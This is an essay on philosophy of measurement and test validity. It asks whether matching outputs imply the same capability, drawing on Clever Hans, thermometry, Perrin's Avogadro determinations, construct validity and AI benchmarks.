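# Whether identical outputs from different processes count as the same capability

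## What is in question when two results agree?

Two systems can give the same answers to the same questions but reach them in different ways, just as two measuring instruments can show the same reading but respond to different things. The question of what such agreement establishes arises in the philosophy of measurement, in psychological testing and, more recently, in the evaluation of AI systems. A standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that lived in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century.

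Hans, a horse owned by the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, answered questions by tapping with a forefoot. He appeared to add, multiply, read, spell and work out the weekday of a date. He also answered strangers when his owner was absent, which was evidence against a trick. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoological garden and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, declared that they had found no tricks, without settling how Hans did it. Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst explained it in *Clever Hans* (1911).

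Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he held up numeral cards that only the horse could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 trials. When the questioner could see the card too, Hans was right in 98 per cent of 42. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them knowing the answers. Hans also found the weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, but the horse's keeper was standing by and happened to know those four. Hans failed on more remote dates.

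The other variation tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered 89 per cent of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 (6 per cent) when he could not. Smaller blinders had given less clear results because Hans strained to see over the edge, and Pfungst suspected that newspaper reports of success with covered eyes came from such tests. Popular accounts sometimes merge the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for example, gives 6 per cent as the result for questions whose answer von Osten did not know.

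Hans was watching the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 + 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

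Suppose someone pushes seven balls to one side of a counting frame. A spectator counts seven, and Hans taps seven times. The two procedures give the same reading, but they don't measure the same property. The spectator's count depends on the balls, while Hans's taps depend on the number the questioner has in mind. When the experimenter turned his back on the frame, Hans tapped nine times for seven balls on one occasion and fourteen times on another.

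If Hans and a schoolchild both answer the same ten sums correctly, there is one procedure and two test-takers, and we can ask whether they have the same capability. That question does not arise when two rulers agree on the length of a table. The two questions are related, though, because inferring equal capability from equal scores assumes that the test measures the same property in both test-takers. The ten sums measure arithmetic in the child and attention to posture in the horse.

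### The terms

An *output* is what an instrument or system produces for a given input, such as a thermometer reading, the answer 85 to 47 + 38, or a horse's seven taps. The *process* is the sequence of causal or computational steps that leads from input to output. For example, adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens is one process that leads from 47 + 38 to 85, and looking up 47 + 38 in a list of sums is another.

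A *construct* is a property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning ability. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test of one construct, theory of mind, which is the ability to keep track of what others believe. In the test, Maxi's chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away, and the test-taker must say where he will look for it. A test-taker can answer correctly by tracking Maxi's belief, by having memorised the test, or by using surface patterns in the wording. Language models also need several orders of magnitude more text than children before they begin to succeed at such tasks, and van Duijn and colleagues take this as a sign that similar scores do not show similar computations. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns how models and children came to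 succeed, not how they now work out their answers.

Even a simple test item can require more than one skill. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluation should rest on explicit theories of capability, uses the question 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. In one model from educational testing, a test-taker who has every skill an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks any of those skills answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. In this model, someone who can add but not subtract and someone who can subtract but not add both have probability g of answering correctly. Their expected scores over many such items are therefore equal, although they have neither skill in common.

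A *capability* is what a system can do reliably over a stated range of tasks and conditions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that researchers often infer a capability from success on tasks that supposedly require it. It proposes a more explicit wording, "model f has capability g over domain A", which requires naming the inputs on which the model reliably behaves as described. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires that average performance over a range of questions and prompts be significantly above a baseline and remain stable under minor changes to either. Both definitions are based only on behaviour, while rival accounts also include the process that produces it.

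The *target domain* is the full range of cases that a capability claim covers, and a test samples some of them. The claim that Hans could add covers sums that nobody present has worked out and questioners the horse cannot see. In his exhibitions, Hans mostly faced easier cases, in which the questioner stood in view and knew the answer.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) defines *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and *competence* as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition relies on human knowledge, so both apply to machines too. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a student who knows the material but panics is competent and performs badly. The panic is an auxiliary factor, which is something outside the capability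 under test that lowers performance. A low score is therefore no more reliable as evidence about competence than a high one. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers neglect this point when they test language models.

A *cue* is a feature of a test that accompanies the right answer but isn't what the testers want to detect. The jerk of the questioner's head was a cue, and it came at the right number because the questioner was counting along. A *shortcut* is a way of getting right answers that works on the test but fails in part of the target domain. Hans's shortcut was to start tapping when the head went down and stop when it came up. This worked for arithmetic, spelling and music, so the horse seemed broadly educated. Tests for AI systems can also contain cues.

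Whether a method is a shortcut depends on which capability is being claimed. If von Osten had claimed only that Hans could respond to head movements too small for a circus manager to notice, the same taps would have been good evidence for it. Pfungst measured the range of that capability and found that the horse's responses were accurate up to three and a half metres from the questioner, with none correct beyond four and a half metres.

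### A perfect score on a sample

Two systems can agree on every problem in a sample and still differ on others. Suppose the task is to add two two-digit numbers. There are 90 such numbers, from 10 to 99, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs. One system adds any pair it is given. Another looks up the sum in a table of 6,000 pairs and fails on the remaining 2,100.

If a test consists of 100 pairs that all happen to be in the table, both systems score 100. If the tester instead chooses 100 pairs at random from all 8,100, the adder scores 100 again, but the table's expected score is 100 × 6,000 / 8,100, or about 74. In most draws, the table's actual score will be within four or five points of that. The chance that it gets every item right is less than one in a trillion.

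The answers to the first test give no sign of the 2,100 failures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two measures of accuracy for AI systems. Benchmark accuracy is the share of right answers on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. The table's benchmark accuracy on the first test is 100 per cent, but its true accuracy over all pairs is 74 per cent. No statistical treatment of the first test's answers could recover that lower figure, because the stored pairs do not represent the rest.

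Choosing test items at random helps a great deal but does not remove the difficulty. A table with 8,000 of the 8,100 entries fails on only 100 pairs, and it has about a 29 per cent chance of a perfect score on 100 random ones. A perfect score on 100 random pairs is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with failure on about 240 of the 8,100. A longer test lowers that number, but to rule out any failures the tester must either try every pair or know something about the process, such as that the system carries out an addition procedure that works for any two numbers.

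A tester can choose sums at random because the domain is a finite list. Nobody has a list of all reasoning problems or all programming tasks, so testers of AI systems often cannot tell whether their items resemble a random sample of the domain or a sample of the stored pairs.

A table that is right 74 per cent of the time does far better than guessing, so it could meet the first condition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* for a capability to add two-digit numbers. Whether it has the capability then depends on the condition about minor changes. If the stored pairs are a random selection, changing a stored pair such as 47 + 38 to 47 + 39 gives a pair that the table lacks about a quarter of the time. The definition doesn't specify whether changing a digit counts as a minor change, so its users must decide.

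### Three strengths of agreement

Equal total scores are the weakest form of agreement. Two tables could each list the sums for 6,000 of the same 8,100 pairs of numbers, with every sum missing from one table present in the other. Both would have an expected score of 74 percent on random items, but for 4,200 of the pairs, more than half, only one table would have the answer.

Totals can also hide how consistently a system succeeds. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. In one case, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none, which gives a pass rate of 60 per cent. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four. If those successes come to 24 of the 40 attempts, the pass rate is again 60 per cent. A user could rely on the model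 for six tasks in the first case but for none in the second.

Two systems agree more strongly when they give the same answer to every item than when they only succeed on the same items. Two pupils may both miss 47 + 38, one answering 75 because she forgot to carry and the other answering 95 because he carried twice. They get the same mark despite their different answers. If a system's answers vary between attempts, a single run is not enough to establish this stronger agreement, and evaluators have to compare how often each answer occurs. The adder and the table of 6,000 sums agree in this stronger way on the test of stored pairs because they give the same answer to each of the 100 items, but they still differ on 2,100 pairs that the test left out.

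The strongest form of agreement is identical answers across the whole target domain. Two systems that agree this fully will also agree on every item of any test drawn from that domain, and will therefore get the same total score. But systems can get the same total while answering different items correctly, and they can agree on every item of a test while differing elsewhere in the domain.

A table of all 8,100 sums gives the same answer as the adder for every pair of two-digit numbers, so no test on those pairs can tell them apart. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether their different processes matter to the capability. The adder can also answer 100 + 100, which the table cannot, but a claim about two-digit numbers does not cover that sum.

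## When do two measuring procedures measure the same quantity?

A carpenter can find the length of a room by laying a metre rule end to end, and a surveyor can find it by timing a pulse of light to the far wall and back. Most people would say that both measure length, despite having almost no steps in common, but the American physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept such as length means nothing more than a set of operations. On this view, known as operationalism, different operations measure different quantities. The carpenter, strictly speaking, measures "length-1" and the surveyor "length-2", as Tal explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013).

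For practical purposes, Bridgman let physicists use one name for what two operations measure, as long as the results agreed within experimental error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes his view that concepts have "joints" where the ranges of two operations overlap. A ruler and a light pulse can both measure lengths in a room, but only the light pulse can measure the distance to the Moon. Bridgman wanted physicists to look for experimental checks whenever they extended a concept to a new domain, rather than assume it stayed the same.

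Operationalism soon drew objections. If length-1 is whatever the carpenter's procedure yields, the procedure cannot yield a wrong length-1, even if the rule has swollen in the damp. It is also unclear how much an operation must change to count as a new one. Measuring with a steel rule might be a different operation from measuring with a wooden one, and so might using the same rule on a warmer day. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that operationalism multiplies concepts, while science needs simple and systematic theories. A law about temperature would have to be split into a separate law for each kind of thermometer. Few philosophers now defend operationalism, but Bridgman's warning about new domains does not depend on it.

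The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach raised a related problem in 1896. Suppose someone marks the freezing and boiling points of water on a mercury thermometer, divides the distance between them into a hundred equal steps, and does the same with a water thermometer. When the mercury stands at 50, the water stands below 30. Just above freezing, the water level even falls as the temperature rises. Mercury seems the better choice, but no one could show that it expands evenly without already knowing which temperature steps are equal.

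Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly, and that "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite application until people choose a standard fluid. Everyone accepts that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is a convention. Mach's claim goes further, because the choice of fluid affects whether the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 80 to 90, and therefore which laws about temperature are true.

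### Correcting the thermometer and the concept

The philosopher Hasok Chang offers another way out of this circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). He argues that investigators alternately corrected the concept of temperature and the instruments, each time starting from what they already had. He calls this process epistemic iteration.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, describes how people came to measure temperature. They began with sensations of hot and cold and noticed that fluids tend to expand when things feel hotter. This let them build thermoscopes, which show that one thing is hotter than another but have no numerical scale. They then used thermoscopes to correct the sensations that had led them to trust the instrument. For example, a cave feels cooler in summer than in winter, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer. People trusted the instrument over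 their sensations because its results varied less between places and observers. Later they added a numerical scale, assuming that the height of the fluid rises in proportion to temperature.

A numerical temperature scale needs fixed points, but the boiling point of water turned out to vary. Water with little dissolved gas can be heated above its usual boiling temperature without bubbling. Investigators had to decide what counts as boiling, where to put the thermometer, and what vessel shape and material to use. They settled on conditions that kept the readings stable.

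Scientists also had reasons for their choice of fluid. By the mid-nineteenth century, Tal notes, experiments had shown that thermometers with some fluids gave more reproducible results than others, which led them to adopt a standard based on the expansion of air. Mach leaves out such evidence when he talks of convention. But the evidence doesn't prove that air expands evenly, because a fluid could expand unevenly in the same way every time.

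William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, looked for a scale that did not depend on any particular fluid. A presentation by National Research Council Canada sets out his two proposals. In 1848 he suggested calling two temperature intervals equal if an ideal heat engine would do the same work across each. In 1854 he started from the heat Q₁ that such an engine takes in at one temperature and the heat Q₂ that it gives out at another. The ratio of the two depends only on the temperatures:

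Q₁ / Q₂ = F(t₁) / F(t₂)

Thomson chose the simplest function, F(t) = t, which makes the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the two heats. The resulting scale doesn't depend on a particular fluid, but Thomson still had to choose F. Mach was therefore partly right, although physicists had far better reasons for choosing this function than for choosing one thermometer liquid over another.

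Chang is a coherentist about measurement. Coherentists hold that a procedure is justified by its fit with theory and other procedures, and that it has no separate foundation. Chang thinks later thermometers are better than earlier ones by standards that scientists inherit and revise, but he denies that "better" here means closer to the truth.

### Testing whether two results agree

No two instruments give exactly the same reading to every decimal place, so metrologists, the scientists who specialise in measurement, need a rule for when a difference matters. Each result comes with a standard uncertainty, which is roughly the standard deviation of the values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity. It covers the scatter in repeated readings as well as doubts about the instrument, such as an imperfect calibration. Two results x₁ and x₂ are compatible if

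|x₁ − x₂| ≤ k × u(x₁ − x₂)

where u(x₁ − x₂) is the standard uncertainty of the difference and k is a number chosen in advance, often 2. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(u₁² + u₂²).

Suppose two thermometers in the same bath read 20.10 and 20.25 degrees, with uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.08. The uncertainty of the difference is √(0.0025 + 0.0064), or about 0.094, and doubling it gives a limit of 0.19. The readings differ by 0.15, so they are compatible. If the uncertainties were 0.02 and 0.03, the limit would be only 0.07, and the same readings would be incompatible.

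Two readings can pass the test just because their uncertainties are large. With uncertainties of one degree each, readings of 20.1 and 22.5 are compatible, because they differ by 2.4 degrees and the limit is 2.8. A pass is informative only when the uncertainties are small enough that the readings could realistically have failed. A failure isn't conclusive either. With k = 2 and normally distributed errors, about one comparison in twenty fails by chance when nothing is wrong.

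The formula changes if the two thermometers share a source of error, such as calibration against the same reference. A shared error pushes both readings the same way, so they should differ by less. If r is the correlation between the errors, the uncertainty of the difference is √(u₁² + u₂² − 2r·u₁·u₂). With r = 0.8, the original uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.08 give a limit of 0.10, so the readings of 20.10 and 20.25, which differ by 0.15, now fail. Applying the test therefore requires knowing something about how the instruments work.

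### Error or a different quantity

Suppose a spring scale and a beam balance both show 10.00 kilograms for a sack of flour at the North Pole. At the equator, the balance still shows 10.00 but the spring scale shows 9.95, a difference too large to come from imprecision in either instrument. Either the spring scale is off by 50 grams, or it is accurate and measures a different quantity from the balance.

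The philosopher Eran Tal argues in *Individuating quantities* (2019) that evidence alone can never settle such a choice. Weighing the sack a thousand times would average out random errors, but not a systematic error, which pushes every reading in the same direction. The usual way to find a systematic error is to compare the instrument with another one, but this works only if the two measure the same quantity, which is the point at issue. Anyone who wants to show that they measure different quantities must first rule out a systematic error large enough to explain the gap, so each question has to be answered before the other. Even if a third instrument agrees with the balance, the spring scale could still have a systematic error or measure a different quantity.

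Tal concludes that a test for whether two procedures measure the same quantity is either empty or circular if it tries to avoid prior assumptions. A test that requires their error-free results to agree is empty, because nobody has error-free results to compare. If we instead require the results to agree after correction, the test is circular, because we worked out the corrections by assuming that the quantity was the same.

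He proposes instead that scientists use models of the instruments to judge whether two procedures measure the same quantity. In the usual model of a spring scale, the spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and the force is the mass of the flour times the local strength of gravity. Gravity is about 0.5 per cent weaker at the equator than at the pole, which accounts for the missing 50 grams. A user who corrects for this difference measures mass, as the balance does, while one who leaves out the correction and marks the scale in newtons measures weight. The spring stretches equally far for both users, but they measure different quantities.

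Coherence has to mean more than agreement after a correction, because a clever enough modeller could invent a correction to make any two procedures agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two conditions that defenders of model-based accounts impose. The assumptions must fit background theory, and the results must be consistent across different instruments, environments and models. The gravity correction does well on both. It also predicts that the spring scale will show about 1.65 kilograms for the same sack on the Moon, while a rule to add 50 grams would be badly wrong there.

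Tal's argument applies to agreement too. At the North Pole the two instruments gave the same number even though one responds to force and the other compares masses. A merchant who never left the pole could think they were the same kind of instrument, since he would never see their results differ. Agreement can also result from an error that happens to cancel a real difference. If the spring had stretched by an extra 50 grams' worth with age, the scale would show 10.00 at the equator and match the other instrument by accident. So concluding from matching results that two procedures measure the same quantity relies on a model just as much as diagnosing a discrepancy does. *The Epistemology of Measurement (2012)*, Tal's doctoral dissertation, argues more generally that scientists can tell error from a difference in quantity only relative to a model's assumptions.

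When two procedures give different results, physicists have sometimes decided that they measure different quantities. Van Fraassen, in *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*, uses the example of a rocket flight. Classical physics assigns the flight a single duration, which every good clock should measure. According to Einstein's theory, clocks in relative motion give different results even when they all work perfectly. Physicists gave up the classical quantity rather than keep looking for a fault in the clocks. The rocket's own clock measures the space-time interval between events on board, and there is no single duration that all the clocks measure. Van Fraassen's general rule is that a quantity exists only if different proper measurements of it agree.

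### Correcting caesium clocks for heat

For atomic clocks, metrologists instead treated the discrepancy as an error. By definition, a second lasts for 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation that a caesium-133 atom at absolute zero absorbs or emits when it moves between two particular energy levels. Real clocks are warmer, and thermal radiation from their surroundings shifts the energy levels. Near room temperature, this changes the frequency by about 1.7 parts in 10¹⁴, or a second in roughly two million years.

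The shift is large by the standards of these clocks. Physics World reported that different groups' estimates of it varied by about 10 per cent, at a time when the best caesium clocks were said to be accurate to one part in 10¹⁵. Ten per cent of the shift is 1.7 parts in 10¹⁵, which is more than that margin. Two laboratories with perfect clocks could therefore have disagreed only because they subtracted different corrections.

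Metrologists say that a clock at 300 kelvin and a clock at 80 kelvin measure the same second and that each needs its own correction for temperature. A strict operationalist might say that the two clocks measure different quantities. Metrologists cannot check the corrections against a clock at absolute zero, because no such clock can exist, but they can compare clocks at different temperatures. The shift they correct for grows with the fourth power of temperature, so it is about 200 times smaller at 80 kelvin than at 300.

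Jefferts, Heavner and colleagues (2014) measured the shift this way for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using two laser-cooled caesium standards. Their uncertainty was a fifth of that in the best earlier direct measurement, and the result supported recent theoretical calculations. The experiment assumed that the two standards would tick at the same rate after every other correction. But theory had already predicted the difference between their uncorrected rates, and the measurement could have contradicted that prediction. The experiment would not have detected an error that affected both standards equally and did not depend on temperature.

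### Perrin and Avogadro's number

Different procedures famously agree on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance. The French physicist Jean Perrin collected thirteen determinations of it in *Les Atomes* (1913). His own best-known experiments used Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains suspended in a liquid.

| What the experimenters studied | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
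|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Suspended grains: how they spread out by height | 6.83 |
| Suspended grains: how far they wander | 6.88 |
| Suspended grains: how they rotate | 6.5 |
| Suspended grains: how they diffuse | 6.9 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near the critical point | 7.5 |
| Blue of the sky | 6.0 |
| Spectrum of a glowing black body | 6.4 |
| Charged droplets in a gas | 6.8 |
| Radioactivity (four methods) | 6.0 to 7.1 |

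The modern value of Avogadro's number is 6.022 × 10²³. Perrin's highest figure is 25 per cent above his lowest, so the agreement was loose by the standards of metrology. His readers were impressed that such different phenomena gave even roughly the same number. The blue of the sky has no evident connection with grains of resin in water, and if matter were continuous, there would be no reason to expect the two calculations to give similar results.

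Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from these results. Isaac describes two realist readings. Wesley Salmon argued that the molecules are a common cause of all the results, and Stathis Psillos argued that their existence is the most likely hypothesis. Isaac himself denies that reaching the claim that matter consists of particles in many independent ways supports it, because all the methods assume it. But none of them assumes the value of the number, and they still arrive at similar values.

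On Van Fraassen's more cautious reading, a theory needs concordant values to link its quantities firmly to experiment. Once it has that link, he sees no further question for science about whether the word "molecule" refers to something behind the phenomena. Robert Hudson, in *The Reality of Jean Perrin's Atoms and Molecules* (2020), thinks people have misread the quantitative argument altogether. He denies that Perrin relied on the convergence of independent methods and sees the reasoning as closer to calibration, which uses an established value to check a new procedure.

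Isaac is right that the methods share an assumption. Each formula contains Avogadro's number because it was derived on the assumption that there are molecules. That assumption guarantees that each experiment will produce some number, but not that the numbers will be close. Their closeness is therefore some evidence for molecules as well, though this relies on inference to the best explanation, which Isaac wants to avoid.

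The four results from suspended grains show how a shared assumption can mislead. They lie between 6.5 and 6.9, or 8 to 15 per cent above the modern value, and three of them are within about 1 per cent of one another. All four calculations use the radius of the grains, so underestimating it would raise all four results, though by different proportions. Whatever caused the error, someone who had seen only the three closest results would have been much too confident in 6.9.

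Robert Millikan's method for finding Avogadro's number had little in common with these. He measured the charge of a single electron by watching charged oil drops move through air. Dividing the charge of a mole of electrons, about 96,485 coulombs, by the charge of one, about 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives 6.02 × 10²³. Brownian motion, which Perrin used as evidence, made Millikan's drops harder to follow.

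### The realist reply

Realists about measurement hold that a quantity has its value whether or not anyone measures it. They point out that scientists speak of accuracy and error, which seem to require a true value. They also offer a simple explanation for why different procedures often give similar results, which is that the procedures respond to the same facts. Coherentists answer that nobody can compare a result with the true value directly, and that a common bias can make inaccurate results agree. Some define accuracy without true values, by how close together the values are that one could reasonably attribute to a quantity given the evidence.

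Isaac accepts almost everything that coherentists say about how measurement developed, but still argues for a modest realism. One of his premises is that procedures with different theoretical assumptions sometimes give the same value, as with Avogadro's number. When they do, the value does not come from any one set of assumptions.

He also argues from precision. Scientists can make a classification tidy by redrawing its boundaries, as astronomers did when they reconsidered whether Pluto was a planet. They have less room to do this with numbers, because the distance between 100.0 and 101.5 is fixed before anyone uses those numbers for temperatures. Repeated measurements can move closer together only if nature is stable at that point. Early measurements gave Avogadro's number to two or three significant figures, and by 2014 scientists had measured it to more than nine.

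Coordinated Universal Time, the world's standard time, is a hard case for this view. The laboratories that produce it take a weighted average of many atomic clocks, giving more weight to clocks that have agreed well with earlier averages. Tal takes the resulting stability as knowledge about how instruments behave, and he thinks it is a mistake to separate what people contribute to it from what nature contributes. Isaac replies that no weighting scheme could produce a precise average from clocks that drifted at random, and that metrologists also check the result against caesium atoms. The check against caesium matters more, because if every clock drifted the same way, the clocks would still agree with one another and only an outside check could reveal the drift.

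Precision is also limited evidence that a measurement is accurate. In 1913 Millikan published a value of 6.062 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number. The third of its four figures was wrong, largely because he had used an inaccurate value for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same viscosity value would have reproduced the error.

Theory can also influence which measurements scientists accept. Thomas Kuhn's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, is Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. The law at first conflicted with some of the best measurements available. Chemists who assumed it was true then improved their techniques until the measurements fitted. The agreement was real, but it was weaker evidence for the law than if the chemists had reached it without knowing what to expect.

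Isaac's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks we create coherence entirely ourselves. It is a weaker answer to Tal, because Isaac claims only that successful measurements locate stable points in the world and the distances between them. He allows that scientists may completely change their account of what those points are. A realist who accepts this still needs theory to determine whether a spring scale and a balance, which agree perfectly at the pole, measure one quantity or two.

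### When agreement is strong evidence

Suppose one method gives 68 for some quantity, and an unrelated second method would be equally likely to give any value from 1 to 1,000. The chance that the second lands within 5 of 68 is about 1 in 100. The chance that three such methods independently land there is about one in a million, too small for coincidence to be a serious explanation. But if all three methods take a crucial figure from the same handbook, and that figure alone pulls their results towards 68, the second and third results add almost no evidence to the first.

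Averaging several instruments does not remove an error they all share. If n instruments each have an independent error with standard deviation σ, and all share a further error with standard deviation τ, the error in their average has standard deviation √(τ² + σ²/n). When σ and τ are both 0.1 degrees, the uncertainty is 0.14 degrees for one thermometer and 0.1005 for the average of a hundred, and no number of thermometers will bring it below 0.1. The readings don't reveal the shared error, because they scatter around their average exactly as they would without it.

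Two measuring procedures can be independent with respect to one assumption while sharing others. Anyone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated seems to assume the answer, since the thermometer works by expansion. Allan Franklin and colleagues point out that one can first calibrate it against a gas thermometer, which holds the volume constant and measures pressure. The two instruments still share other assumptions, such as that bodies in contact reach the same temperature, but they don't share the one under test. Van Fraassen gives the example of air-flow sensors in car engines. One type measures the cooling of a hot wire and another the movement of a small vane, and engineers need a model of the moving air to tell whether the two signals agree. If that model is wrong in a way that affects both sensors, comparing them will not reveal the error.

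Psychologists face the same problem with tests of abilities, where they call it construct validity, but they usually have much weaker theories to work with than metrologists do. Metrologists can often make independence a formal requirement. Before redefining the kelvin through the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy, they wanted several groups to obtain the same value by at least two independent methods, according to analytica-world's *A big step towards the redefinition of the kelvin*. They can determine the constant from the speed of sound in a gas or the electrical noise in a resistor, and an impurity in the gas would distort only the first measurement.

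## If two tests agree, do they measure the same ability?

No theory of reasoning predicts how many items on a reasoning test someone will get right, so psychologists rely heavily on correlations between tests. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl provided a theory for this practice in their 1955 article *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The article deals with properties that have no agreed standard to check scores against.

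Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting it to other constructs and to observable things. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as measures of the construct. For example, a theory might predict that reasoning ability grows during childhood, helps people learn algebra and is unrelated to neat handwriting. Testers can check whether scores on a new reasoning test follow this pattern. If untidy writers score lower, either the test or the theory may be at fault, and the result alone doesn't show which. Tal made a similar point about physical instruments.

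Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* describes the network as useful in theory but lacking a method that researchers could apply. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They looked for evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different constructs agree less. A correlation between two reasoning tests is evidence only of convergent validity, because either test might correlate just as well with tests of spelling and typing speed.

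### Two abilities in two formats

Suppose a school tests its pupils' reasoning and vocabulary, using multiple-choice questions and written answers for each. The matrix below uses invented numbers to show how the four sets of scores might correlate.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Vocabulary, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Vocabulary, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
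| Vocabulary, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.60 | 0.45 | (0.85) | |
| Vocabulary, written | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistently each test measures whatever it measures. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that they replace each test's correlation with itself, which would always be 1.

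The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.60, and so do the two vocabulary tests, so tests of the same ability converge. Tests that share neither ability nor format correlate less, at 0.45. But reasoning and vocabulary tests in the same format correlate at 0.70, so a pupil's multiple-choice reasoning score predicts their multiple-choice vocabulary score better than it predicts their written reasoning score. The tests therefore lack discriminant validity, which can't be seen from the 0.60 correlations alone.

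The extra agreement between tests in the same format is a method effect. For instance, some pupils may be good at ruling out wrong options, which helps them on both multiple-choice tests. Testing the same ability raises the correlation by 0.15, from 0.45 to 0.60, while using the same format raises it by 0.25.

It doesn't follow that format matters more than ability to a pupil's score. Suppose each score is the sum of an ability part, a format part and random error, all independent of one another. Let *a* and *m* be the shares of the variance in scores that come from ability and format. If φ is the correlation between the two abilities and ψ the correlation between the skills that the two formats require, then

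a + ψm = 0.60 (same ability, different formats)

φa + m = 0.70 (different abilities, same format)

φa + ψm = 0.45 (different abilities, different formats)

If the two formats require unrelated skills, ψ is 0, and ability accounts for 60 per cent of the variance and format for 25 per cent. The tests then fail because reasoning and vocabulary are closely related, with a correlation of 0.75. If the format skills instead correlate at 0.6, perhaps because careful reading of instructions helps with both formats, ability accounts for only 22.5 per cent and format for 62.5 per cent.

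Both solutions leave 15 per cent for error, which matches the reliability of 0.85, so the school cannot use the matrix to choose between them. It could add a format that seems to have nothing in common with the others, such as spoken questions, but it would then be relying on a judgement about what each format requires.

### Whether the ability causes the scores

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), the Dutch psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. They held that correlations can be evidence for this causal claim, but that validity does not consist of correlations.

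Even a perfect correlation between two tests would not show that the same ability causes both scores. Suppose every year at a school adds the same amount to each pupil's arithmetic and French, and nobody learns either subject anywhere else. If the tests are free of error, arithmetic and French scores correlate at exactly 1 because both depend only on years of attendance, and a teacher could use either to predict the other. But the French test does not measure arithmetic. If one pupil then takes private arithmetic lessons, her arithmetic score goes up and her French score does not change.

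Scores on two tests with "reasoning" in their titles might agree because both draw on one ability, or because they draw on two abilities that happened to grow together in everyone who took the tests.

Correlations also depend on who takes the tests. In a class where every pupil has attended for four years, all the pupils know the same arithmetic and French, so the small differences in their scores are due to chance. The correlation is then close to zero, although neither test has changed. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a test is invalid, because the group may simply have little variation.

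The causal view is hard to apply because testers need an account of what the property is and how it produces answers, which they lack for most psychological tests. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl could also reply that the laws in a network may include causal ones, and that the only way to support a causal claim is to test its predictions. Both sides would learn something from the private lessons. They would disagree about a case in which every predicted correlation held but the property did not produce the scores, and there the causal view seems right. Pfungst hid the numbers from the questioner to see whether changing a suspected cause would change the horse's taps, and a longer record of the horse's successes would not have replaced that experiment.

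### How AI benchmarks agree

AI researchers usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Few check agreement the way Campbell and Fiske recommended. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others for similar properties. Most articles defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately.

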